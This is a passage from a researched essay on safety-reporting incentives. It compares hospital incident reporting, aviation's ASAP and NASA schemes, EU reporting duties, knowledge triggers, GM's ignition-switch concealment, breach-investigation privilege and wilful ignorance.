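The inspector general's study of patients discharged in October 2018 also found reasons other than fear of lawsuits for missing reports. Staff had not recognised 46% of the events that hospitals missed as reportable harm, according to Periop Leader (2025). For another 20% they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's illness, and for 16% they had no established practice of reporting it. Staff thought that other systems should have caught a further 8%, and 4% came to light after the patient had left.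 Even if fear of lawsuits explained all of the remaining 6%, removing it would have added at most that share of the missing reports. The true share could be higher, because staff may not have admitted such fear to a federal inspector, but legal privilege would not lead staff to report harm they had not recognised.

National trends look more favourable to the Act. The inspector general found that hospitals captured a much larger share of harm events in 2018 than in October 2008, a month before the department issued its final rules (Federal Register, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, 2008). But the two figures are not strictly comparable, and they do not separate PSO members from other hospitals.

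Evidence from elsewhere suggests that confidentiality encourages reporting but is not enough on its own. The number of reports from Danish pilots kept falling after journalists obtained some of them, but many Massachusetts hospitals neglected a strictly confidential system for years.

Florida would be a good place to measure the effect, because internal records there became more exposed to use in court in 2004, 2008 and 2017, while the duty to report stayed broadly the same. Researchers would need to compare internal reports per patient in Florida with those in a state that kept its privilege, and check both against chart reviews. The Charles case shows that Southern Baptist's staff were still filing occurrence reports years after the vote, but not whether they filed fewer or left more out.

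### Who has most to fear from disclosure?

The risk that a record will be used in court probably affects the written analysis of an incident more than the first report. A nurse's report mainly records facts that a patient's lawyer could also get from the chart or by questioning her. An analysis may add that the hospital had known of the danger for a year and had rejected a remedy as too expensive. This information is far more useful in a lawsuit, and the managers who write analyses are more likely than nurses to know that.

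The privilege also gives the nurse little protection from her employer, whom she is most likely to fear. The Act forbids the hospital to punish her for making a report in good faith, but it can still use what she wrote in a disciplinary review because, as Brasher noted, the department's rules let a hospital use work product internally for any purpose, expressly including discipline. Nurses may therefore still be afraid to report even if the hospital succeeds in keeping their reports out of court.

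The Act protects analyses more firmly than reports. A hospital can remove a nurse's report from the protected system before sending it to the PSO, but it cannot remove an analysis it did there. If a regulator wants an analysis, the hospital has to do a new one from unprotected records.

The best evidence that people write differently when their records might be disclosed comes from British family doctors who said they had changed how they recorded their reflections after the Bawa-Garba case. However, they feared prosecution and losing their licences more than being sued. In the United States, hospitals put effort into separate databases and appeals. This shows that their managers care about disclosure, but it doesn't show that staff would otherwise write less.

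Written accounts can also be poor for reasons unrelated to the courts. Nuckols described a study at two hospitals in which a third of incident report narratives lacked the detail needed to judge whether the event was preventable or what contributed to it. Narratives about errors included such details much more often than narratives about harm. Hospitals could therefore get more useful reports by telling staff what to describe, regardless of the law on privilege.

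A candid analysis helps other hospitals only if someone shares its findings. In 2019 HHS OIG reported that 31 of 74 PSOs could not contribute to the national database because they did not use the standard format. It also recommended doing more to explain the programme's value to hospitals that had not joined. The Act does not protect those hospitals' internal reports. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had fallen short in promoting learning nationwide. Patients have therefore lost access to some records without the full benefit that Congress expected in return.

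Legislators could keep analyses of incidents out of court while leaving the basic facts open to the patient. This would preserve candour where exposure would probably damage it most, but a patient's chart seldom explains why an error happened, and the analysis may be the only document that does. England's duty of candour suggests a partial remedy, in which a hospital could keep the analysis out of court but would still have to tell the family the findings.

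## How do US airlines get employees to report their own violations?

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) joins an airline in promising not to punish employees for honest mistakes they report. This is easier to arrange for airlines than for hospitals, because the FAA both regulates airlines and licenses their pilots. A US hospital can promise a nurse that it won't punish an honest error, but it can't make that promise on behalf of her licensing board. American Airlines started the first version of ASAP in 1994, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). ASAP protects employees who report but, unlike Danish law, doesn't require them to report.

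### One wrong altitude, step by step

The current rules are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an advisory circular, which is official guidance without the force of law. They work as follows:

1. The airline, the FAA and the employees' union, if there is one, sign an agreement covering a group such as pilots or mechanics. Any of them can withdraw at any time.
2. An employee who has made a mistake or noticed a hazard sends a report to the airline's programme manager. There is no fixed deadline, although a long delay can count against the report.
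3. The programme manager passes the report to a committee of three: a representative of the airline's management, a union representative and an FAA inspector.
4. The committee investigates and decides by consensus whether to accept the report. Each member has to find the decision acceptable, even if they would have preferred another. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides.
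5. The committee rejects reports of reckless or deliberate violations, of events outside work, and of events that seem to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. It may also reject a repeat of a violation that it has already tried to correct.
6. If the committee accepts the report, it can require corrective action, such as training or counselling, which should stay out of the employee's personnel file. The FAA takes no action against an employee who completes it.

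Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend to 11,000 feet. The first officer sets 10,000 by mistake, and the captain notices at 10,600 and climbs back. No other aircraft is nearby, and the controller notices nothing wrong. Both pilots file reports telling the committee that the controller's message came while they were running a checklist, so the captain never checked the setting. The committee accepts the reports and asks both pilots to practise the check with an instructor. It also recommends that the airline move the checklist to a quieter part of the descent. The airline may refuse, but the programme manager must then record why.

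The FAA calls the pilots' reports "sole-source" because all the evidence in this case comes from them. The committee does not count lateness against a sole-source report, so pilots who reported a month later could still be protected.

If the controller had also reported the deviation, the FAA would have its own evidence and could open an investigation. But once the committee accepted the pilots' reports, the FAA would hand that investigation to the inspector on the committee and take no action against the pilots. The airline cannot use the contents of an accepted report to discipline the pilots but, unlike the FAA, it can act against them on evidence it obtained independently.

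Staying silent is risky too. If only the captain reports, the committee can invite the first officer to file her own report, and if she doesn't, her possible violation goes to the FAA for investigation. Reporting is voluntary, but a pilot has a strong reason to report any mistake that a colleague or controller might reveal.

An employee who broke a rule on purpose gets much less protection. If the captain had descended early to save time, the committee would reject his report. The FAA could then start its own investigation using the flight number, the time and the nature of the violation, but not the rest of his report. If he had been drinking, both the FAA and the airline could use the whole report against him.

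This leaves out much of what David Marx called at-risk behaviour, the shortcuts he wanted employers to address with coaching. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) cites an example from the FAA's earlier guidance, in which a mechanic knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant on an engine valve to avoid a delay. If the mechanic thought the lubricant was harmless, Marx would probably have coached him and tried to find out why the approved one was hard to get. ASAP gives him little reason to report what he did, so the programme should work better for slips than for shortcuts.

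### Why would a pilot believe the promise?

Each party gives something up:

| Party | Gives up | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The chance that nobody finds out | Protection from FAA action, and from discipline based on the report |
| Airline | Discipline based on the report, and some control over what the FAA hears | Early warning of problems that only its staff know about |
| Union | The option of opposing all retraining | A say in each member's case |
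| FAA | Penalties for mistakes in accepted reports | Information it would otherwise seldom get |

AeroSafety World (2008) noted that pilots have mainly feared FAA enforcement, while flight attendants have mainly feared discipline by their employer. The FAA's signature therefore matters more to a pilot than the airline's, because only the FAA can promise not to suspend a licence. The FAA inspector who hears the case also has authority over the investigation, so a pilot doesn't need to worry that another FAA office will reach a different decision.

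Having the FAA on the committee also makes the airline's own promise more believable. If managers punished a pilot for something in a report, the union's representative would probably find out and could complain to the inspector. Either the union or the FAA could then end the agreement, and the airline would lose its best source of information about pilots' mistakes. But the circular sets no fine for an airline that breaks its promise, so the threat works only to the extent that the airline wants to keep the programme.

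An airline might still discourage reports that reveal the airline's own violations, such as faulty training. To reduce this problem, the FAA has a separate Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, under which a company can avoid a penalty if it discloses a violation and promptly fixes the cause. This applies even if the FAA has already learned of the violation from an employee's ASAP report, so the employee's report need not lead to a fine for the airline.

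### How the programme lapsed at four airlines

Between 2006 and 2008, pilots at four airlines stopped taking part in the reporting programmes, although the FAA was a party to every agreement. Delta's pilots withdrew in December 2006. Their union objected that the airline was giving extra check rides (tests of flying skill) to pilots who had filed reports. According to Delta's managers, the union thought the airline should not even interview those pilots. The programmes at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, when they came up for renewal.

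American and the union could not agree on when the airline could discipline a pilot over an event it had learned of independently. The FAA's promise did not resolve this, because the dispute was about the airline's powers. At Delta, the dispute was about how to distinguish correction from punishment. The Air Line Pilots Association told the DOT Office of Inspector General that many pilots regarded any extra training as punitive. A manager may see a simulator session as help, but a pilot who fails it could lose the right to fly.

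Each programme also expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. A safety manager at American told AeroSafety World that the problems would probably not have arisen without this requirement. Rory Kay, the pilots' association's safety chairman, wanted to keep some form of renewal, because new managers and union officials have to build trust again. Delta's programme returned in January 2009 and US Airways' by that May. The FAA has since made the programmes continuous, with a review every two years.

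The agreements also could not bind the courts. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 of the 50 people aboard. A federal judge later upheld an order for Comair to release ASAP reports, because Congress had never passed a law to keep them confidential in court. American hospitals had gained such a privilege for some of their safety records only in 2005.

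### Is it an amnesty?

Unions complained that airlines were too harsh, but the transport department's inspector general thought ASAP could be too lenient. The inspector general's 2009 audit began with a death in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006. A contract mechanic was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident through ASAP within 24 hours, and the committee accepted their report. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline. When another FAA inspector complained that the pilots had been reckless, the committee member gave a copy of the confidential complaint to the airline and the union. The pilots received warning letters.

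The inspector general wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, since federal investigators examine them anyway and protecting the people involved would reveal little new information. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with investigators, because they trusted the programme. This is plausible, given that the Dutch pilots and controllers whom Houtman interviewed tended to report only what others could discover. Investigators can recover an engine's settings from its instruments, but only the pilots can explain what they were thinking. However, when someone has died, protecting the people involved is much harder on the family than it would be after a near miss. The FAA did not adopt the exclusion, and its 2020 circular does not list accidents among the exclusions.

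The evidence that people saw ASAP as an amnesty was limited. In the FAA's annual reviews, five of the ten pilot committees that responded in 2005 said that outsiders regarded it as a "get out of jail free" scheme, as did two of twelve in 2006 and one of four in 2007.

The auditors' criticism that the FAA learned too little from the reports was stronger. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter, but the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements and left out what the other reports contained. The records stayed on the airlines' own computers, partly to protect confidentiality, so the FAA could not look for national trends. Repeated reports of the same errors don't necessarily show that an airline's programme is ineffective, though the auditors drew that conclusion when altitude deviations and missed checklist items came up quarter after quarter. Pilots at any large airline will sometimes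 set the wrong altitude, and if the reports had suddenly stopped, it would have been more likely that pilots were afraid to report their mistakes than that they had stopped making them.

### Southwest and the danger of forgiving a company

The most serious case of leniency involved the disclosure scheme for companies. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines realised that it had missed inspections for fuselage cracks required by an airworthiness directive, an FAA order to correct a known danger. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline encouraged it to formally disclose the lapse, which would allow it to avoid any penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March, even though Southwest had kept flying some of the affected aircraft after discovering the problem.

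Two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. In April 2008 a House committee examined allegations that Southwest, with the FAA's complicity, had allowed at least 117 planes to fly in violation of the rules. Scovel (2009) told senators in *The Federal Aviation Administration's Role in Safety Oversight of Air Carriers* that the FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with FAA directives since 1999.

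The FAA then ordered a nationwide audit. Faced with enforcement action, American Airlines grounded more than 350 aircraft and cancelled 3,100 flights in four days, disrupting travel for more than 250,000 passengers. *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), a review commissioned by the transport secretary, described how critics first accused the FAA of being too close to the airlines and then, within days, of being too harsh.

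The reviewers still recommended keeping voluntary disclosure. Fatal accidents had become so rare that further improvement depended on learning about small events, most of which only the people involved knew about. The reviewers also warned that the programmes would be lost if abused. The FAA began requiring senior managers to review companies' disclosures.

Waiving penalties for a company is riskier than waiving them for a pilot. When the FAA forgives the pilots in the altitude example, the airline can still retrain them and move the checklist. But if the FAA forgives an airline that has not fixed the problem, passengers remain in danger, and nobody else may have the authority to ground the aircraft. Penalty-free disclosure therefore works only if the regulator checks that the company has fixed the problem. An employee who knows the company hasn't fixed it may reasonably conclude that telling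 either the company or the regulator is pointless.

### NASA's scheme, which leaves out the employer

An older programme, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, keeps reports away from both the employer and the regulator. It grew out of the investigation of a crash into a mountain. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain earlier, and that airline had warned its own crews but not the rest of the industry, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. The system opened in April 1976 and has received over 1.5 million reports, according to Aero Crew News' *Searching for Safety in the Airline Industry Part Two*. The FAA provides most of the money, and NASA runs the system.

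NASA puts the anonymised reports in a database that anyone can search, and alerts the authorities to hazards. It passes reports of accidents to investigators, and those reports are not protected. There is no committee or retraining. The FAA usually waives its penalty for an accidental violation, but the pilot's airline has made no promise of leniency. Because the airline doesn't know who reported, it also can't ask the pilot what happened or correct the pilot's technique.

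The employer's promise seems to matter a lot, judging by air traffic controllers' reports. Controllers work for the FAA, which is also the regulator. For more than three decades they could report to NASA, but they submitted only about 1% of the reports it received. The FAA then gave controllers a protected programme of their own, and NASA began processing copies of that programme's reports in November 2009. Controllers' share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Some of the rise may have occurred because copying made it easier for reports to reach NASA, and because controllers' recorded errors were also increasing. But controllers still had to write the reports, and officials at NASA's system thought the reports had become more candid and detailed.

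### Would the FAA have found out anyway?

ASAP spread widely without any legal duty to join. By January 2009, 73 carriers had 172 agreements, of which 66 covered pilots and only 14 covered flight attendants. Two years later, 62 of the 94 airlines in the FAA's main category had a programme, according to FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011). Airlines without one most often said they were too small or lacked the resources (13 answers), and only four answers mentioned disagreements with a union. A voluntary programme may therefore miss the small companies with the fewest safety staff.

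When the FAA asked airlines what they gained, the most common answer was safety information that they could not have obtained otherwise. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. This estimate is a prediction by organisations that were campaigning for legal protection, not a count of reports that were the only source of their information. The total number of reports is also hard to calculate because the programmes overlap. The FAA estimated that at least 60% of the reports NASA received from airline employees were also ASAP reports.

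Airlines could measure candour more easily than hospitals can, because they could compare pilots' reports with data from aircraft recorders instead of reviewing charts. In 2011, 33 of the 94 airlines routinely analysed such data. Recorders miss confusion on the flight deck that never changes the aircraft's path. The comparison would also overstate candour if pilots mostly reported what they knew the recorder had captured.

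ASAP's figures show that large numbers of employees will report their own mistakes when nobody compels them to. They don't show what fraction of mistakes employees report, or how many more they would report if they had a legal duty to. Employees in ASAP are still under some pressure to report. Immunity is valuable to a pilot only because the FAA can otherwise punish violations, and sometimes learns of them from radar or a colleague.

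### Fewer penalties and fewer deadlines

Until 1 October 2015, the FAA closed an accepted ASAP report with a warning notice or a letter of correction if it had other evidence of the violation. It ended this practice under a broader compliance policy of using whatever works best to bring people back within the rules and prevent a repeat. This made reporting safer, but it may also have made ASAP less valuable to pilots, because they gain less from reporting an honest mistake first if the FAA is likely to respond with training anyway.

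In 2018 Congress created a presumption that an employee's report qualifies for the programme unless the committee finds a reason to reject it. The FAA used to expect reports within 24 hours. According to AIN (2017), the agency's director of flight standards said this worked well for flight operations but that the agency wanted more flexibility. A mechanic, for example, may not discover a mistake until the next inspection. The 2020 circular left timing to the committee.

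The FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026) lets a corporation cover all its employees with a single agreement, though each airline or repair station it owns keeps its own committee. Such an agreement could extend protection to groups that have often lacked it, such as flight attendants.

Since 2015 the FAA has required airlines to run a safety management system, which must include a confidential way for employees to report. According to the 2026 notice, an airline can use ASAP to meet this reporting requirement. Because the duty falls on the airline and employees can still choose whether to report, it gives managers a reason to ask for reports without giving employees a new reason to fear making them.

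### Europe's compulsory version

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, places a duty on individuals as well. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and some other staff must report listed events within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer's analysis reveals a safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the employee's report and, in principle, final results within three months. Staff can report other events voluntarily and receive the same protection.

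The regulation also writes just culture into law. It defines this as a culture in which staff are not punished for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Employers may not penalise employees for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or very serious negligence. They must adopt internal rules to put this into practice, after consulting staff representatives, and each country must name a body to which employees can complain. European pilots' protection does not depend on good relations between the union and the airline, whereas Delta's pilots lost theirs when the two fell out.

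The American protection is broader in other ways. European authorities must not start proceedings over an inadvertent violation if they know of it only because someone reported it under the regulation. If other evidence also revealed the wrong altitude, the European pilots could lose this protection, whereas the FAA would still take no action against American pilots whose reports the committee had accepted. The European protection also does not override national criminal law, so it might not prevent another prosecution like the one at Schiphol.

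European managers have less discretion than American hospital managers over what reaches the regulator, because the law requires them to forward every listed event. That could make pilots more cautious about what they write, or it could reassure them that managers won't withhold their reports. As in Denmark, the number of reports alone can't show which effect occurred, because the duties and the protections took effect together.

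The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by November 2020, and in particular to consider whether it had helped to reduce accidents and deaths. That result matters most to passengers, but fatal airline accidents in Europe are so rare that it is hard to tell from their number whether pilots have become more candid.

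## Can a duty that starts with knowledge reward not knowing?

A European airline has 72 hours to tell the authorities about a listed event, but the 72 hours start only when an employee reports it. Many reporting duties work in a similar way, since nobody can report what they don't know. They have a knowledge trigger, meaning that the duty or its deadline begins when the organisation discovers or becomes aware of an incident. Managers may then prefer not to look for problems and prefer that staff not mention them. Some laws counter this by treating an organisation as if it knew what it should have known, which is called constructive knowledge.

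### Whose knowledge counts?

| Duty to report | Whose knowledge counts | Does it include what the organisation should have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from medical devices (US) | Medical staff at a hospital; usually any employee of a manufacturer | Not expressly |
| Risks from chemicals (US) | Any employee able to appreciate the information | Yes |
| Dangerous consumer products (US) | Any employee likely to appreciate the information | Yes, including what an investigation would have found |
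| Breaches of personal data (EU) | The organisation, once it is reasonably certain | No, but it must be able to detect breaches |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a hospital as aware of a device failure once its medical staff have information about it. If the device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital has 10 working days to report, under another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. If a faulty pump kills a patient and the nurse files an internal report eight working days later, the risk manager has two working days left, so she has good reason to want nurses to report quickly.

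ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care* suggests that a facility could instead start counting when its reporting manager receives the internal report, or when it learns the result of an investigation. Under either reading, the hospital loses no reporting time if the nurse is slow. Under the second, a slow investigation also gives it more time to report.

Manufacturers must file ordinary reports within 30 days of any employee becoming aware of a reportable event. Urgent reports are due within five working days, but unless the FDA has asked for them, only some employees' awareness starts that period. According to RegDesk's account of FDA guidance, these employees include people who handle adverse event reports and people who supervise technical staff. A supervisor can start the five-day period by reading a trend analysis, which gives her a reason not to ask for one.

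The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The company has 30 days from obtaining the information, according to *Basic Information*, a page from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's policy also covers information that a prudent person in the same position could be expected to have (EPA, 2003). EPA sets standards for companies' internal reporting procedures too. It explains that when an employee reports a risk, the company must tell her whether it informed the agency and, if it did not, that she has a protected right to do so herself. A manager who ignores her report therefore can't be sure that the agency won't hear of it.

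Consumer-product law goes furthest in denying firms a benefit from not knowing. *Imputed knowledge* treats a firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints, including through a "reasonably expeditious investigation". The firm has time to investigate, but it can't delay the point at which the law treats it as knowing by ignoring a complaint. Presumed knowledge also counts as "knowing" for civil penalties, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

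Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, an organisation has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB's) *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and allows it a short investigation first. A manager could therefore delay the deadline by putting off the test that would make her certain. But under the guidelines, organisations should have measures for establishing promptly whether a breach has happened, and the law firm Wyrick Robbins warns clients in *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* that they probably can't gain time by investigating.

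### When does it pay to look?

A simple model shows when a duty discourages an organisation from looking for problems. The organisation might be a hospital deciding whether to pay for chart reviews, or an AI developer deciding whether to review its test logs. Looking costs *k* and finds a problem with probability *q*. Reporting a problem costs *r*, including any penalty and bad publicity. If the organisation doesn't look, a problem that exists surfaces anyway with probability *d* and costs *L*. Looking is cheaper on average when

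*k* + *qr* < *qdL*

Suppose that *k* is 1, *q* is 0.1, *d* is 0.3 and *L* is 100. Not looking then costs 3 on average. With no duty to report, looking costs 1, so the organisation looks. If it has to report and reporting costs 10, looking costs 2 on average, so it still looks. If reporting costs 40, looking costs 5 on average, so it doesn't. The more expensive duty therefore stops the organisation from finding problems that it could have fixed.

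A legislature can restore the incentive to look through constructive knowledge, which raises *L*, the cost of being caught not knowing. If *L* doubles to 200, not looking costs 6, and the organisation looks even though reporting still costs 40. A safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who meet stated conditions, instead lowers *r*, the cost of reporting. If it cuts *r* from 40 to 15, looking costs 2.5, less than the 3 that not looking still costs. Regulators could also inspect more often, but with *r* at 40 and *L* at 100, they would have to raise *d* above 0.5.

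Dividing the inequality by *q* shows that the organisation looks only if *r* is less than *dL* − *k*/*q*, which is 20 in the original example. The term *k*/*q* is the average cost of finding one problem. If problems are rarer and *q* is only 0.03, *k*/*q* rises to about 33, and the organisation wouldn't look even if reporting cost nothing, so the reporting duty isn't the cause of its ignorance.

The model assumes that the organisation reports whatever it finds, although it could find a problem and hide it. It also assumes that finding a problem avoids the whole of *L*, but victims may still sue over harm that has already happened. *L* covers only the organisation's own losses, so it can be far smaller than the harm to patients or customers. The model also leaves out conscience, which leads many people to look for dangers even when it isn't in their interest.

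The person who decides whether to look may also not bear the organisation's costs. If a manager has an even chance of changing jobs before a problem surfaces, her own *d* is 0.15 and not looking costs her 1.5. She wouldn't look even when reporting costs 10. She may also learn of problems without looking, because staff may bring her bad news unasked. She can then keep *q* low by making them feel unwelcome.

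### General Motors and the word "stall"

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, for example if the driver's knee knocked the key. This stalled the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

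The duty to report such defects has a particularly weak trigger. According to *Consent Order*, the 2014 settlement between the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and GM, a carmaker must notify NHTSA if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. The five-working-day deadline runs from that decision, so a company can delay the deadline by putting off the decision.

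GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014) told senators in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that engineers had known about the stalls since the Cobalt went into production but did not regard them as a safety issue. In 2004 and 2005, the engineers investigating the car didn't understand that turning the key to the "accessory" position disabled the airbags. Because they saw the stalls as an inconvenience, they asked whether each possible repair was worth the money.

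GM's choice of words helped keep the problem in that category. In February 2005, a notice to dealers mentioned a potential "stall" (Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014)). That December, GM removed the word from the draft of a bulletin that also went to NHTSA. The manager who drafted the bulletin called "stall" a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the car, and other employees confirmed a concern that the word might attract NHTSA's attention (CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014)).

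GM later taught this caution more widely. Slides from a January 2008 training session, which NHTSA attached to its order, list words for engineers to avoid in reports and presentations, from "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus" to "defect", "dangerous" and "failure". GM told engineers to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

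Some of the advice was sensible. An engineer can do more with a note that the wipers ran for a few seconds and then stopped for several minutes than with "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". But the list also included the words people need to raise an alarm. In October 2005, an employee's Chevrolet Impala shut off at 45 miles per hour when she hit a pothole. She emailed colleagues that it was a "serious safety problem" and predicted a big recall, according to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The words "serious", "safety" and "problem" were all on the 2008 list. GM recalled the Impala in June 2014, almost nine years after her email.

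The slides quoted rivals' internal memos, including one that lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at trial, so GM was worried about juries as well as the regulator. Some employees told Valukas they took no notes in safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, according to Business Standard.

### Did GM not know, or not want to know?

People disagreed about how much of GM's ignorance was genuine. Valukas described engineers who misunderstood their own cars and committees that lacked urgency. One engineer had concealed a change to the switch by keeping the old part number, which confused investigators for years. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, replied that GM managers had treated stalling as a safety defect before. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, NHTSA's acting head, Friedman (2014), said that GM's engineers, investigators and lawyers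 all knew about the defect.

GM was paying Valukas's law firm, and Jennings (2016) argues that lawyers who report on company culture tend to conclude that nobody intended misconduct. They can then overlook how pressure to save money makes people underestimate a risk without meaning to. Cost pressure of this kind fits the early years, when engineers misclassified the stalls and then had no reason to investigate the airbags.

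It is less convincing for the later ones. By 2011 staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and suspected the switch, and GM's outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages. In September 2012 a GM engineer wrote that a driver's knee could turn off the ignition and that the airbags would then not deploy. GM still did not decide to report the defect until 31 January 2014. By then it had lacked a decision more than information, and the legal deadline for reporting depended on when it decided.

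NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum for a related series of violations. This was about $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars in the recall, so lawsuits probably made up much more of *L* than the fine did. The order's other terms changed the trigger more than the fine did. They barred GM from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy. For a year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue under consideration, so the regulator no longer had to wait for GM to reach a decision.

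The order also required GM to disavow the advice on wording, strengthen its internal reporting process and enforce its ban on retaliation. GM started a programme called Speak Up For Safety, but it also dismissed 15 employees after the Valukas investigation. Representative Diana DeGette told the House hearing that a source close to GM had said the dismissals made staff more afraid of losing their jobs. This evidence is second-hand, but some employees could reasonably have concluded that having known about a problem put their jobs at risk.

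### What companies avoid writing down after a data breach

A company can also know that something went wrong but avoid putting the cause in writing. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers and specialists in security, risk and insurance. They found that American companies often put a lawyer in charge of investigating a breach, partly because legal privilege may then keep the findings from people who sue.

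Some lawyers said they had tried to prevent risk assessments that marked glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. When investigators did write reports, lawyers often told them to leave out remarks about best practice, according to The Stack. The researchers concluded that these precautions significantly undermined many firms' ability to learn from attacks.

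This privilege, unlike the one for hospitals' safety analyses, protects a report because it serves legal advice. Using the report to repair the company's systems can therefore weaken the protection. JD Supra's *Preserving Privilege* warns companies against sharing such reports widely, and notes that reports full of technical findings and recommended repairs look like ordinary business documents. As a result, the engineers who most need the findings may never read them.

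The money at stake explains the caution. California lets victims of some breaches claim $100 to $750 each, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, so a breach affecting 100,000 Californians could cost a company $10 million to $75 million. The lawyers worried mainly about lawsuits, not regulators, but a duty to notify people of a breach can also alert them that they could sue, making reporting more expensive. The interviews describe how companies limit what they record, but don't establish how often they do this or how many later breaches it caused.

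### Audits that companies carry out on themselves

Environmental law provides more direct evidence about how companies decide whether to look for violations. In Colorado, the brewer Coors discovered emissions that regulators might never have detected, and faced a large penalty. Several states then made companies' voluntary environmental audits legally privileged, and in December 1995 the EPA adopted a policy of reducing penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations.

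Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, pointed out that a regulator has to give firms an incentive both to test for violations and to correct them. A heavy fine encourages a firm to correct a violation it knows about, but may discourage it from testing. Waiving the fine makes testing less risky for the firm but gives it less reason to avoid violations. They proposed making the fine depend on how hard the firm had investigated. In the looking model, this would lower *r* for an organisation that looked and raise *L* for one that did not.

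Companies did disclose violations under the EPA's policy, but *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that these were minor compared with the violations the EPA's own inspections uncovered. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations because disclosure would still have been expensive, or they may never have looked for them. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations. Inspectors also presumably concentrate on places where they expect serious violations, which could explain part of the difference.

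*Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* notes that the EPA's only formal evaluation of the policy was a voluntary 1999 survey of a few companies that had used it. Most were satisfied, but they were the companies for which disclosure had been worthwhile, and the survey did not cover companies that had decided not to look for violations.

### Deliberate ignorance and poor detection

In *Contrived Ignorance*, the legal philosopher David Luban (1999) observed that criminal defence lawyers seldom ask clients whether they committed the crime. They ask what evidence the police may have, and interrupt a client who seems about to confess. The lawyer can then truthfully deny knowing that the client is guilty. A safety manager can preserve the same deniability by asking an engineer whether a part "meets the business case" but never whether it could kill someone.

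*Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that deliberate ignorance is culpable only if the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. Managers can be justified in not knowing who filed a report, for instance, because confidential reporting schemes such as Naviair's depend on it.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey applied the question to institutions rather than individuals, arguing in *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012) that ignorance can help an organisation deny liability after a crisis. *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), from the University of Essex, says powerful people can stay ignorant by refusing to ask the right questions, without lying or destroying evidence. This helps explain GM, where no executive had to order anyone to misclassify the stalls. But the idea can be applied too widely, because an organisation that fails to notice a danger may benefit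 from its ignorance without having chosen it.

American criminal law has a stricter test. To prove wilful blindness, a prosecutor must show at least that the defendant suspected the incriminating fact and deliberately avoided confirming it (Simons, 2022). The test works poorly against an organisation that divides its information so that nobody becomes suspicious. GM's files held a 2007 police report linking the switch to the airbag failures, but the lawyers and engineers working on those failures didn't learn of it until 2014.

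One way to tell deliberate ignorance from poor detection is to see how closely an organisation examines the same events when it has no duty to report them. In 2009 GM staff gave a senior executive a presentation that discussed the stalls in terms of reducing warranty costs and did not mention airbags, accidents or deaths. The company could evidently collect information about the switch when the aim was to save money. By this test, hospitals' failure to identify harm looks more like poor detection, because staff often don't recognise the harm. Better training and chart reviews would help, while heavier penalties would mostly punish people for not reporting harm they hadn't recognised.

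### Which remedies would make organisations look?

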